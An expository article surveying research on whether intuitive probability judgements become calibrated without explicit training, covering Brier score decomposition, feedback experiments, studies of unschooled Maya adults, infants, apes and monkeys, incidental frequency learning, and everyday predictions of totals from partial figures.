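# Can intuitive judgement become well calibrated to probability without explicit training in probability?

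## What it means for an intuition to be calibrated

An intuitive judgement of probability is a quick sense of how likely something is, formed without working it out. A person's judgements are well calibrated if the probabilities they give match how often those things turn out to be true. For example, if they call many different things 70% likely, about 70% of them should be true. Most people face uncertain events far more often than they are taught probability, and many are never taught it at all. The question is whether this experience alone can make their intuitive judgements well calibrated.

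With some qualifications, people's choices and actions can become well calibrated to probability without explicit training, but this is more doubtful for the probabilities they state as numbers. Schulze and Hertwig (2021), in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, reviewed experiments on infants, adults and other animals. They concluded that first-hand experience of events often supports sound statistical judgement where a written summary of the same chances does not. They add that experience does not guarantee sound judgement, because the events a person encounters can be unrepresentative. For stated probabilities, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, found poor calibration in most of the research they reviewed, with weather forecasters as the main exception. Other studies have found good calibration in a few more groups, including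 expert bridge players. The people who do well have mostly judged many similar cases and learned the results soon afterwards.

### Intuition and calculation

An intuitive judgement is a quick judgement whose grounds the person cannot state. Gigerenzer (2008), in *Gut Feelings*, defines it as a judgement that appears quickly in consciousness, comes from a process the person is not fully aware of, and is strong enough to act upon. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, defines intuitive responses as those people reach with little apparent effort and little or no conscious deliberation.

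Unlike an intuition, a calculation has steps that anyone can check for mistakes. The chance of drawing two aces in a row from a full pack, for example, is 4/52 for the first ace times 3/51 for the second, or about 1 in 221. A card player who merely feels that two aces in a row would be remarkable has also made a judgement, but it can be tested only by comparing it, and many more like it, with what happens. Calculation and intuition also tend to produce different kinds of error, according to the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, whose work Hogarth summarises. One misplaced decimal point can throw a calculation out enormously. An intuition, which pools many cues at once, is rarely exactly right but also rarely far out, unless some bias pushes it steadily in one direction.

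Intuition and deliberation are not sharply separated. Hammond placed most thinking between the two, and Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, argue that the same rules can underlie both. Testing calibration doesn't require settling that dispute, because it needs only the judgements and the outcomes. It matters more that, as Hogarth points out, many intuitive responses began as deliberate ones and became automatic with practice. The speed of a judgement is therefore not evidence that it was untaught. A physician's instant impression, for example, may originate in a lecture on diagnosis.

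### Calibration, resolution and coherence

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and it exists only over many judgements. Someone who gives a proposition a 70% chance has not necessarily made an error if it turns out to be false. But as Lichtenstein and colleagues point out, if a judge gives a 70% chance to each of 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true, something is wrong with the judge's estimates. Overconfidence means stating more certainty than one's accuracy warrants, for example, when only 70% of the propositions given an 80% chance are true. Underconfidence is the reverse. When the answer is a range, such as a low and a high guess for a country's population, overconfidence means making the range too narrow.

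To measure calibration, a researcher groups judgements by their stated probability and compares that probability with the share of the group that came true. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the two, so 0 is perfect. Resolution is how far a judge's probabilities separate the cases that happen from those that do not. It is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall frequency of the event.

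Both are parts of the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each judgement one takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result; the score is the average, and lower is better. Allan Murphy later showed that it splits into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

The base rate is how common the event is before any evidence about the particular case. If the base rate is *f*, the base-rate uncertainty is *f* × (1 − *f*). This uncertainty is largest when the event happens half the time, and no judge can change it.

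Two forecasters give the chance of rain for each of 100 days, 50 of which turn out to be rainy. Forecaster A says 50% every day. Forecaster B says 90% on 50 of the days, and it rains on 40 of those. On the other 50 days B says 10%, and it rains on 10.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

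A is perfectly calibrated, since it rained on half the days that A called 50%. B is overconfident, since it rained on 80% of the days B called 90% and on 20% of the days B called 10%. Both gaps are 0.1, so B's squared calibration error is 0.01. But those rain frequencies are each 0.3 away from the overall frequency of 0.5, which gives B a resolution of 0.09 and makes B's forecasts more useful than A's for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

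Perfect calibration can therefore be uninformative. Meteorologists have long made this point, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) repeats that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. Zhu and Ebert, who work on checking weather forecasts, also point out that statistical correction can always fix calibration after the fact but cannot add resolution. Replacing B's 90% with 80% and B's 10% with 20% would improve the score from 0.17 to 0.16. The 0.01 gained is B's calibration error, and the 0.09 by which the corrected forecast beats A is B's resolution. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives both terms this way, as differences between scores. No such correction can improve A's score, because A's numbers do not differ between days.

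Real novices can have the opposite problem. In the experiment behind *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 people without expertise looked at pictures of white blood cells, half of them cancerous, and judged the probability that each cell was cancerous. Over the first 100 pictures, their answers fell on the correct side of 50% about 70% of the time, so they could partly tell the cells apart. But almost half of their answers were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. Their average calibration error was about 0.065, a typical gap of about 25 percentage points, and their resolution was between 0.047 and 0.059. With those figures, the sum above gives a Brier score between 0.25 and 0.27. They would have done about as well, or slightly better, by answering 50% every time.

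A person's probabilities are coherent if they agree with one another under the rules of probability, whether or not they match the world. For example, the chances of rain and of no rain must add up to 100%. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, compare a coherent but miscalibrated judge to a metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long, which gives consistent but wrong measurements. An incoherent judge is more like an elastic rule, and they argue that such a judge cannot be systematically well calibrated. Suppose that every day someone gives 70% to both "it will rain tomorrow" and "it will not rain tomorrow". Exactly half of those statements will come true, not 70%, whatever the weather does.

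Coherence alone is not enough for calibration, even in theory. *A subjectivist view of calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviewed theorems on when a coherent Bayesian, a reasoner who follows the rules of probability and updates by them, should expect to be calibrated. In practice, the link between coherence and calibration looks weak. Wright and colleagues report that two of their own earlier studies found no relation between how incoherent a person was and how badly calibrated. A course in the rules of probability mainly teaches coherence, whereas calibration also requires knowing how often things happen, which a person might learn outside a classroom.

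### The feeling and the number

A sense of certainty is the non-numerical feeling of how likely something is. A stated probability is the number a person gives for that feeling. Either can be wrong while the other is right. Imagine a gardener whose feeling about rain is excellent, strong before wet days and weak before dry ones, but who has never had any use for percentages. She may say "90%" for a feeling that precedes rain seven times in ten. Her neighbour feels nearly certain far too often, but he has embarrassed himself enough to say "70%" whenever he feels that way, and his numbers are sound although his feeling is inflated. (It is harder to say what makes a feeling "right" than what makes a number right. At the least, it should be stronger for the things that happen more often.)

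There is some evidence that people make errors when they translate what they know into a number. Wright and colleagues describe a test in which 36 students forecast short-term public events, such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar within two months. The students answered in both probabilities and odds, and 29 of them were better calibrated in probabilities. Their knowledge of the events is unlikely to have changed with the scale, so the difference probably arose when they turned that knowledge into an answer. The psychologist Gideon Keren used the same distinction between what people know and how they express it to explain the numbers that bridge players gave.

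Inconsistency in choosing numbers also worsens calibration. Suppose a person correctly feels that each of a set of events has an even chance, but reports 60% half the time and 40% the other half. Events in both groups still happen half the time, so the person looks overconfident even though the feeling is unbiased. Wright and colleagues note a sizeable literature in which this kind of random error explains much, though not all, of the miscalibration researchers observe.

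A calibration curve alone cannot show whether errors come from people's feelings of confidence or from how they turn those feelings into numbers. Researchers in the blood-cell experiment fitted a curve relating each person's stated odds to the true odds on a logarithmic scale, where a slope of 1 would mean that the stated probabilities were neither too extreme nor too close to 50%. The average slope at the start was about 0.28. For a judge with that slope and no other bias, a stated 90% corresponds to a true frequency of about 65%. The novices could have produced the same curve by feeling much too sure or by feeling moderately sure and choosing large numbers.

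### What counts as training

"Training" can mean three things, which a person may have in any combination. Instruction is teaching in the rules of probability or techniques for judging it. Number practice is repeatedly stating probabilities and seeing how they turned out, without being taught rules. Outcome experience is seeing events and their results without being asked for probabilities, as when a shopkeeper watches which customers come back. In the strictest sense, someone "without explicit training" has had only outcome experience. A looser but still defensible sense includes someone with years of number practice and no instruction, because that person has learned to use the probability scale by trial and error.

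Feedback also comes in two kinds. With outcome feedback, people learn the right answer after each judgement. With performance feedback, they see how their stated probabilities compare with their hit rates over many judgements, for example that they were right 70% of the time when they said 90%. Both kinds use the same outcomes, but people who get only outcome feedback have to work out this comparison themselves, usually from memory.

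Experiments often combine instruction with feedback. In Stuart Oskamp's 1962 study, as Lichtenstein and colleagues describe it, undergraduates read personality-test profiles of hospital patients, judged whether each patient was there for psychiatric or medical reasons, and stated their confidence. One group learned four simple rules for reading the profiles and, for a while, was told after every ten profiles which answers were right. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, while their average confidence stayed at 78%. Another group saw their calibration curves after every 50 profiles and discussed ways to improve with the experimenter. Their accuracy stayed at 68%, and their confidence fell from 78% to 74%. Calibration improved in both groups, through greater accuracy in the first and lower confidence in the second. But both groups received some instruction along with the feedback, so neither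 improvement can be attributed to feedback alone.

Clarke's 1960 experiment, described in the same review, comes closer to pure practice with numbers. Five listeners tried to identify words through noise and marked their confidence on a probability scale divided into five ranges. After each of twelve practice tests, they scored themselves and checked whether the proper share of their answers in each range was correct. They then looked well calibrated on average across all the words, but they were overconfident about words that were hard to hear and underconfident about easy ones. They seem to have learned the right overall level of confidence without learning to adjust it for individual words, a problem that an average can hide.

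Even the novices in the blood-cell experiment were not strictly untrained. They had brief instruction in probabilistic judgement, and the researchers told them that half of the cells would be cancerous. Schulze and Hertwig would count the information about the cells as description, which is a summary in words or symbols, rather than experience, in which people learn how often things happen by dealing with them.

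Asking people for probabilities and then showing them the outcomes already gives them practice at estimating probabilities. The cleanest evidence on whether intuition can become calibrated without explicit training in probability therefore comes either from the first estimates people give, before they see any outcomes, or from tests that don't require numbers.

### Choosing, acting and stating a number

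The least demanding question to ask someone about probability is which option is more likely. The answer shows only how the person ranks the options, since someone who thinks the chances are 55 to 45 will pick the same one as someone who thinks they are 99 to 1. Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013), in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, asked people which of two targets would be easier to hit, and they point out that distorting the probabilities without changing their order leaves the choices unchanged. Much of the evidence on infants is of this kind or weaker, since researchers often infer what a baby expects from how long it looks at an outcome.

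People can also act as if they knew the odds. Someone reaching quickly for a target beside a penalty zone should aim a little away from the zone, by an amount that depends on how widely their touches scatter. Success takes more than a ranking, but a person can succeed with a mistaken idea of the odds. Zhang and colleagues simulated a player who knew how widely the touches scattered but wrongly took them to be spread evenly over a disc, when they clustered in the middle. The player's aim was off by less than a millimetre on average, and the winnings came to 97% of the possible maximum. Good results in such a task therefore show that a person behaves sensibly under uncertainty, but not that the person has the right probabilities.

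Calibration error can be calculated directly only when people state their judgement as a number, and even then the form of the question matters. A researcher may ask for the probability that a statement is true, from 0 to 100%, or may ask the person to pick one of two answers and then say how likely it is to be right, from 50% to 100%. Lichtenstein and colleagues explain that in the two-answer version, the base-rate term of the Brier score reflects how often the person picked correctly, so it measures knowledge rather than how common an event is. Brier scores from the two kinds of question are not directly comparable.

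Unlike choosing or acting, stating a number also requires skill in using a percentage scale. An adult who has never used one may repeatedly choose the better bet and still say 95% for things that happen 70% of the time. This adult would be poorly calibrated despite choosing well, but could still have learned from experience.

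## Unschooled adults, infants and apes judging random draws

People who have never been to school can often tell which of two chance outcomes is more likely. Some of the best evidence comes from *Probabilistic cognition in two indigenous Mayan groups* (Fontanari, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2014), a study of Kaqchikel and K'iche' Maya adults in remote parts of Guatemala who had no formal education and had not learned to read or use written numbers. They looked at sets of coloured chips or tokens and bet on what someone would draw, without ever having to state a probability.

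### Maya adults with no schooling

*Basic understanding of posterior probability* (Girotto and Pighin, 2015) describes a problem that tests whether people revise a bet when they learn something new. A box holds five red chips, four round and one square, and three green chips, all square. Before the experimenter draws a chip, red is the better bet, with five chances in eight. The experimenter then draws a chip, keeps it hidden and says that it feels square. Three of the four square chips are green, so green is now the better bet. Someone who always bets on the more common colour would choose correctly before the draw but incorrectly after learning the shape.

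*We don't need no education to weigh up chance* (2014), a press report, describes another task, in which participants chose which of two containers was more likely to yield a red token. One had a higher proportion of red tokens, while the other had a lower proportion but more red tokens in total. Medical Xpress, in *Humans could have an innate sense of probability, research shows* (2014), describes a further task, in which people predicted whether two chips drawn at random would match in colour, which requires thinking about pairs. If a set contains two red and two green chips, two of the three chips left after the first draw are the other colour, so a mismatch is twice as likely as a match.

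The 20 Maya adults reliably chose the correct answer in every test, and Mayan schoolchildren aged 7 to 9 did about equally well. Fontanari and colleagues call the adults' performance indistinguishable from that of the schoolchildren and of a control group of Italian adults, though the Italians did slightly better according to the press report. With so few people, a modest difference could easily go undetected. If 18 out of 20 people answer a question correctly, for example, the true rate in their population could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The comparison with the children is still useful because they had a little schooling but far less life experience than the unschooled adults. If either schooling or long experience were essential, one group should have done clearly worse.

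*Intrinsic whole number bias in an indigenous population* (Alonso-Díaz, Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2019) points out a flaw in the container task. The container with the better odds also held fewer losing tokens, so the Maya could have chosen correctly by avoiding losing tokens, without comparing proportions. But that shortcut doesn't explain why people changed their bets after learning a chip's shape.

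### What infants expect from a random draw

Maya adults have seen chance events all their lives, so their success cannot show how much experience such judgements need. Infants have had far less experience, but they can't answer questions, so researchers time how long infants look at an event, assuming that they look longer at what they did not expect.

Fei Xu and Vashti Garcia used this method with eight-month-olds in 2008. An experimenter shakes a closed box, shuts her eyes, takes out five ping-pong balls one at a time and puts them in a transparent container beside the box (procedure reproduced in Bownds, 2008). She takes out four red balls and one white on half of the trials, and four white and one red on the other half. Then she opens the front of the box to show what is inside, and the researchers time how long the infant looks. In the first experiment, the box held nine red balls for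 every white one, and the infants looked longer when the sample had been mostly white (described in Denison, Reed and Xu, 2012).

This was an easy contrast. In a random draw of five balls from a large box with that mixture, the chance of getting exactly four red balls is about 33%. The chance of exactly one is about 0.05%, some 700 times smaller. The infants' longer looks suggest that they can tell a likely sample from an extremely unlikely one, which is much easier than telling a 60% chance from a 70% chance.

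Later experiments make it less likely that the infants noticed only that a mostly white sample looks unlike a mostly red box, because infants also take account of how the balls are drawn. Schulze and Hertwig describe experiments in which 11-month-olds disregarded balls that could not be drawn because Velcro strips held them in place. Infants' expectations also depend on whether the person drawing can see into the box and pick what she likes.

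Many researchers have doubted that looking times can support conclusions like these. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested the method by combining 76 published and unpublished studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. They concluded that infants look longer at events that look new and, independently, at events that conflict with what they understand about the world. Johns Hopkins University's OneNeuro Initiative, in *Babies' long looks* (2024), described the result as validating the technique. The analysis concerned how infants reason about physical events and other people's minds, so it supports the method more directly than the findings on random draws.

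### Proportion or number?

Xu and Garcia's box held both a greater number and a greater proportion of red balls than white ones, so an infant could have succeeded by attending to number alone. In 2014, Stephanie Denison and Fei Xu used lollipops to try to separate number from proportion. *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?* (Placì, Fischer and Rakoczy, 2020) describes the procedure. A one-year-old first crawled towards either a pink or a black lollipop, showing which colour the child preferred. The experimenter then showed the child two transparent jars with different mixtures of the colours and covered them. With her eyes closed, the experimenter took one lollipop from each jar and hid each in a separate cup, so that the child saw only the sticks. The child then moved towards one of the cups.

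In the first experiment, 75% of the 24 infants chose the cup filled from the jar with the better odds. In the second, the better jar held 16 lollipops of the preferred colour and 4 of the other, giving an 80% chance of drawing the preferred colour. The worse jar held more lollipops of the preferred colour, 24, but also 96 of the other, giving a 20% chance. Infants again chose correctly more often than chance would predict.

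Placì and colleagues have two main objections. The parents knew what was going on and held their children until the choice, so they may have given hints without meaning to. Many of the 24 preferred lollipops in the worse jar may also have been hidden among the 96 others, making the better jar seem to hold more preferred lollipops.

They ran their own version to deal with both problems. Parents wore opaque glasses, and the experimenter used wide boxes that left every item visible. The items were plastic eggs, either blue with a toy inside or white and empty. One box held 9 blue and 3 white eggs, and the other held 16 blue and 48 white. Only 17 of the 34 infants chose the egg from the better box, as expected from guessing. But the infants did little better (18 out of 31) when one box contained only blue eggs and the other only white ones, a task that requires no sense of probability. Almost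 half of the infants had already been excluded because they didn't pick the blue egg in the preference test. Those who remained may not have cared much about the toy either, so their failure is weak evidence against a sense of probability.

Preschoolers had more difficulty with the same experiment. Of 34 children aged 3 and 4, 24 chose correctly when the outcome was certain, but only 18 did when they had to compare proportions. Khemlani's *New Cognition paper on how children understand probabilities* (2016) describes a similar, earlier finding by Vittorio Girotto and colleagues. They gave 3- to 5-year-olds choice tasks like those infants had passed, and only the 5-year-olds chose well when the outcome was uncertain. In one experiment, a machine made the draw so that the children would not suspect a trick. The 3-year-olds were right about 90% of the time when the outcome was certain, but still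 at chance when comparing proportions. Some have had more success with tasks designed for this age group, and researchers still disagree about the age at which children can compare proportions.

It would be odd for children to have an ability at one, lose it by three and regain it at five. The infants in the lollipop study may have been responding to something else, or older children may use misguided strategies that infants don't have. A large replication of the random-draw experiments could help to decide between these explanations, but nobody appears to have run one. There is some reason for caution about infants' choices in general. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a project across many laboratories, retested the well-known finding that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who gets in the way, and found evidence against that preference.

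### Apes and monkeys

Great apes have passed a more tightly controlled version of the lollipop test. In *Apes are intuitive statisticians*, Rakoczy, Clüver and colleagues (2014) tested chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans at Leipzig Zoo. Each ape saw two transparent buckets containing banana pellets and carrot pieces. Nearly all the apes preferred the pellets. An experimenter took one piece from each bucket without letting the ape see it, then offered both closed hands. She crossed her arms on half the trials so that an ape could not succeed just by pointing to the side with the better bucket.

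| Experiment | Better bucket (banana : carrot) | Worse bucket (banana : carrot) | Trials with the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test | 64 : 16 | 16 : 64 | 71% |
| Banana in the minority or absent | 16 : 64 | 0 : 80 | 84% |
| Banana in the majority in both | 80 : 0 | 64 : 16 | 62% |
| More banana in the worse bucket | 20 : 0 | 100 : 200 | 80% |
| Basic test, no cues from the experimenter | 64 : 16 | 16 : 64 | 64% |
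| More banana in the worse bucket, no cues | 12 : 3 | 100 : 400 | 63% |

The apes did better than chance in all six experiments. They did not need to learn the answer during the test, since 20 out of 28 chose correctly on the first trial of the basic version. When the buckets were opaque, they found the banana on exactly half of the trials, so they were not locating it by smell.

An ape could also have chosen correctly every time by avoiding the bucket with more carrots. Rakoczy and colleagues reply that an ape using this strategy should do best where the carrot counts differ most, but the apes did about as well with 3 carrots against 400 as with 16 against 64. A later experiment ruled out the strategy by using equal numbers of less-preferred items, and apes still performed well.

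Even so, the apes' success rates did not follow the difference in odds. They chose correctly on 84% of trials when the chances of banana were 20% and zero, but on only 63% to 71% when the chances were 80% and 20%. Perhaps a bucket with no banana is especially easy to reject. These rates measure how often the apes picked the better bucket, not how likely they judged themselves to succeed.

Monkeys have done less well. Placì, Eckert and colleagues (2018), in *Long-tailed macaques (Macaca fascicularis) can use simple heuristics…*, gave 11 macaques a similar choice with grapes and ordinary monkey food. The monkeys beat chance when the better bucket also held more grapes, choosing it on 64% and 60% of trials in two versions. They chose correctly on only 55% of trials when the better bucket held 12 grapes and the worse one held 100, and on 59% when both held the same number. Neither result was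 reliably above chance.

This is not strong evidence that macaques lack the ability, because only 11 animals were tested and 59% is almost the same as the 60% that did count as success. One female, Maja, chose correctly on all 12 trials when the numbers of grapes were equal. She was right on 10 of 12 when the experimenter put the grapes in first, so that she could see them all. But when the worse bucket held 100 grapes, she was right on only 5 of 12. Placì and colleagues suggest that a monkey able to compare proportions may still find it hard to pass up the larger pile of food.

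### The pull of larger numbers

Larger numbers can also influence people even when the odds are equal, which psychologists call whole number bias. Someone with this bias might prefer drawing from a bag with 50 winning balls out of 100 to drawing from one with 5 out of 10. Alonso-Díaz and colleagues looked for the bias among the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian rainforest. The participants averaged about four years of schooling but had no instruction in probability.

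Each participant saw pairs of sheets with red and black dots and chose the sheet with the better chance of red. The researchers first tested 86 people with spoken instructions alone, and could not tell whether those people were judging by proportion or by number. They then added practice pairs with feedback for a new group, which had to get all six pairs right before the test. Nearly all of the 76 people who passed could then compare proportions. They were right 98% of the time when the two sheets had the same number of red dots, and 94% of the time when the better sheet had fewer.

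When the odds on the two sheets were equal, the group as a whole did not favour larger numbers, and chose the sheet with more red dots 43% of the time. The 36 people whom the researchers classed as judging by proportion did favour them, choosing that sheet 72% of the time. Part of this figure may come from how the researchers classed people. For most participants, no test pair distinguished judging by proportion from choosing the sheet with fewer black dots, so the researchers put people who kept choosing the smaller numbers on equal pairs into a different class. If everyone had guessed on both equal pairs, leaving out those who picked the smaller numbers twice would still have raised the figure for the rest from 50% to 67%.

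The last 24 participants provide better evidence because they saw extra pairs that ruled out the black-dot strategy. Among those who made no mistakes, 22 of the 24 choices between equal odds went to the larger number, though these choices seem to come from only about 12 people. The 72% figure for the full group of 36 was close to the rate among American adults in a similar task, so a lack of schooling probably does not cause the bias. This bias matters for calibration because someone may compare chances correctly when they are far apart and still have a distorted sense of certainty when they are close.

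### Choosing before seeing any outcomes

These experiments are less informative about learning from experience than they first appear, because seeing what is in a box is different from learning how often each colour comes out. Schulze and Hertwig, who blame many adult failures on problems described in words, do however count the infant tasks as experience. Girotto and Pighin argue that people solve the chip task by comparing how many chips could produce each outcome, such as five for red and three for green. This takes only a rough sense of quantity, and people can do it without having watched any draws.

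That helps to explain how apes could succeed on their first trial and infants with so little time to learn. Much of the ability may therefore come before experience with chance outcomes, although even infants have spent months watching objects move and mix. The ability also keeps developing through childhood. De Keersmaeker, Supply and colleagues, in *The Development and Prediction of Probabilistic Reasoning in Young Children*, followed 292 children with no formal instruction in probability from preschool to the third year of elementary school. The children became steadily better at comparing probabilities, and those with stronger early number skills did better. They took longer to improve at making two probabilities equal, which requires more than picking the likelier outcome. The improvement could come from growing up, learning about numbers or everyday experience with chance.

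Watching outcomes can even mislead young children. Girotto and Pighin report that children who correctly bet on red for a single draw often go wrong when asked to predict each of a series of draws from the same box. Many switch to whichever colour they did not predict last time, although red remains the better bet on every draw.

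## Frequencies and durations learned without trying

Outside experiments, people can seldom inspect the full set of outcomes. They have to learn how often a bus runs late, or how long films usually last, from the buses and films they encounter, and hardly anyone keeps a record. This kind of learning starts early. Schulze and Hertwig describe evidence that babies pick up statistical patterns in speech, in musical tones and in what they see. Adults also learn a good deal about how often things happen and how long they last without meaning to, but what they learn is not always a probability.

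### Remembering how often

Hasher and Chromiak (1977), in *The processing of frequency information*, showed words to students at four ages, from second grade to college. Each word appeared between zero and five times, and the students then judged how often they had seen it. Only some knew in advance that they would be asked this. The second graders, about seven years old, registered the differences as well as the college students did. In a second study, young adults practised counting frequencies, and some were told exactly how accurate they had been. Neither the practice nor the feedback improved their judgements.

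People who don't expect a question about frequency may still be trying to memorise the words. To prevent this, Hasher, Zacks and colleagues (1987), in *Truly incidental encoding frequency information*, disguised words and pictures as materials for another task, such as solving anagrams, completing sentences or naming pictures. Across four experiments, adults still reliably remembered how often items had appeared. In one experiment, people who were warned about the test did no better than those who weren't.

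Lynn Hasher and Rose Zacks concluded that memory records frequency automatically. *Automatic and effortful processes in memory* (Hasher and Zacks, 1979) defines an automatic process as one that takes almost no attention, does not interfere with whatever else the person is doing, and works equally well under all circumstances. Their later review, *Automatic processing of fundamental information* (1984), extends the claim to many kinds of naturally occurring events and finds that instructions, practice, age and ability make no difference to how people take in frequencies.

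In 1986 the psychologists Moshe Naveh-Benjamin and John Jonides tested frequency judgements against this strict definition and found that a demanding second task made them worse, and that people's intentions and strategies also mattered. People also tend to underestimate how often the most frequent items appeared, which leaves the order of the items intact but distorts the numbers. These findings are consistent with a weaker claim, that people can learn something about frequencies without intending to, though they probably need to notice the items.

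Estimating a probability from a remembered count also requires some idea of how many times the event could have happened. A commuter who remembers that the early bus was late about six times cannot say how likely it is to be late tomorrow unless she knows roughly how often she has taken it.

Thinking hard about a frequency may even make the estimate worse. *Intuition and Unconscious Learning*, an essay by the blogger lukeprog, describes an unpublished experiment by Haberstroh, Betsch and Aarts in which people performed several behaviours many times and then estimated how often they had done each. Half answered spontaneously and half after careful thought, and the spontaneous answers were more accurate. Careful thought seems to have led people to search for examples and judge frequency by how easily the examples came to mind (the availability heuristic). A single unpublished experiment is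 weak evidence for a general rule, and people may have an unusually good memory for actions they have just performed.

### Feelings that follow the total

Tilmann Betsch and colleagues studied what people learn when events have values as well as frequencies. In their experiments, described in *Intuition and Unconscious Learning*, participants watched 20 to 40 advertisements and expected questions about them. Meanwhile, a ticker at the bottom of the screen showed 70 to 140 returns for four to eight fictional shares. The researchers had told participants that the ticker was only there as a distraction. After answering the questions about the advertisements, participants unexpectedly had to say how they felt about each share.

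Participants could not remember the returns or say what the sums or averages were, and they reported going by gut reaction. Yet their average ratings put the shares in exactly the order of their summed returns. With four shares, a perfect order would occur by chance once in 24 times, so a single small experiment would not be strong evidence, but this was a series of experiments. However, the ratings were averaged over many participants, so they could follow this order even if many individuals' ratings did not.

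The result is striking, but a sum is the wrong quantity for many purposes. Suppose the ticker shows two shares. Share A appears 20 times, gaining 4 in 12 appearances and losing 1 in the other 8. Share B appears 10 times, gaining 4 in 9 appearances and losing 6 in the other.

| | Times shown | Sum of returns | Average return | How often it gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share A | 20 | 40 | 2 | 60% |
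| Share B | 10 | 30 | 3 | 90% |

Someone whose feelings follow the sum will prefer A, although B has the better average and gains far more often. If they take this preference as a sign that A is more likely to go up next time, they will misjudge the probability, even though the feeling accurately reflects what they saw. The error comes from unequal exposure. When two shares appear equally often, the one with the higher sum always has the higher average too, though it can still be less likely to gain.

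### Predicting a total from one observation

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked undergraduates to predict a total from one partial figure. For example, they asked how much a film would take altogether if it had taken $10 million so far, and how long a poem was if a friend's favourite line was line 5. Students in two groups, one of 208 and one of 142, each answered five such questions and were told not to make complicated calculations. Each student saw only one figure for each quantity. When predicting a man's lifespan, for example, a student was told that he was 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96.

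The best answer depends on how the totals are distributed. Most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums, so their totals roughly follow a power law, in which the frequency of a total *T* is proportional to *T*^(−*g*). A larger *g* means fewer very high totals. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assume that one is equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its earnings. The chance of hearing that a film has earned *t* so far is then proportional to 1/*T* if its total *T* is at least *t*, and zero otherwise.

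Bayes's rule says to multiply how common each total is by how probable it makes the observation. This gives *T*^(−*g*) × 1/*T*, or *T*^(−(*g*+1)), for totals of at least *t*. To find the probability that the final total exceeds some value *x*, one adds up this quantity over all totals above *x* and divides by the sum over all totals above *t*. The result is

P(T > x) = (t/x)^g

A sensible guess is the median, the value that the total is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Setting the probability to 1/2 makes (*x*/*t*)^*g* equal to 2, so

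best guess = t × 2^(1/g)

The rule is to multiply the amount seen so far by a fixed number. For the films in Griffiths and Tenenbaum's data, that number was about 1.5, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.7. A film that has taken $6 million should reach about $9 million, and one that has taken $40 million should reach about $60 million.

Multiplying current age by 1.5 would give absurd predictions for lifespans, with a 10-year-old girl dying at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather living to 112. Leaving aside deaths in infancy, lifespans follow a bell-shaped curve, with an average of about 75 years and a standard deviation of about 16 in the data that Griffiths and Tenenbaum used. No simple formula gives the best guess of a person's lifespan from their current age, so a computer has to find it numerically. With this average and standard deviation, the best guess stays close to the average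 for a man well under 75, whether he is 18 or 51. It rises to about 85 for a man of 75 and about 101 for a man of 96, so the predicted remaining years decrease with age but never reach zero.

The reigns of pharaohs and the terms of members of the US House of Representatives roughly follow an Erlang distribution, in which very long durations are much rarer than under a power law. A third rule then gives the best guess of the total duration, which is the time so far plus a constant.

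| Quantity | Best guess from the figure so far | Students' median predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespans, film running times | Near the average at first, later slightly above the figure | Matched |
| Film earnings, poem lengths | A fixed multiple | Matched |
| Terms in the House | A fixed number of years more | Matched |
| Reigns of pharaohs | A fixed number of years more | Too high |
| Baking times for cakes | No simple rule, since the real times are irregular | Close |
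| Time on hold by telephone | Unknown, since the real distribution is disputed | Could not be checked |

The students' predictions about pharaohs' reigns had the right form, but they added too many years. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years, whereas the curve fitted to the real reigns gives about 16. The students should have added about 6.5 further years, but someone who believed the typical reign was 30 years would have added about 12.4. That mistaken belief accounts well for the predictions. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students reasoned by analogy with modern monarchs and did not shorten the reigns enough for ancient conditions. If so, people can infer the shape of a distribution from something familiar, but they need experience of the thing itself to get the scale right.

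The participants were students, and they may have learned some of the figures at school or from the news. Life expectancy is widely quoted, and few 20-year-olds have known many people from birth to death. They are more likely to have learned running times and baking times through experience.

Whether the predictions were "optimal" also depends on how the observed figure came about. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that a favourite line is equally likely to fall anywhere in a poem. Marcus and Davis, in *Supplement to “How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?”*, checked this against a collection of favourite passages and found that the passages cluster at the beginnings and ends of poems. They also compared predictions of how many lines remain, because even a poor guess at the total looks good if the student already knows about most of the lines.

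| Position of the favourite line | 2 | 5 | 12 | 32 | 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines remaining, students' predictions | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 28 |
| Best guess if a favourite line can fall anywhere | 9 | 9 | 4 | 11 | 19 |
| Best guess from real favourite passages | 10 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

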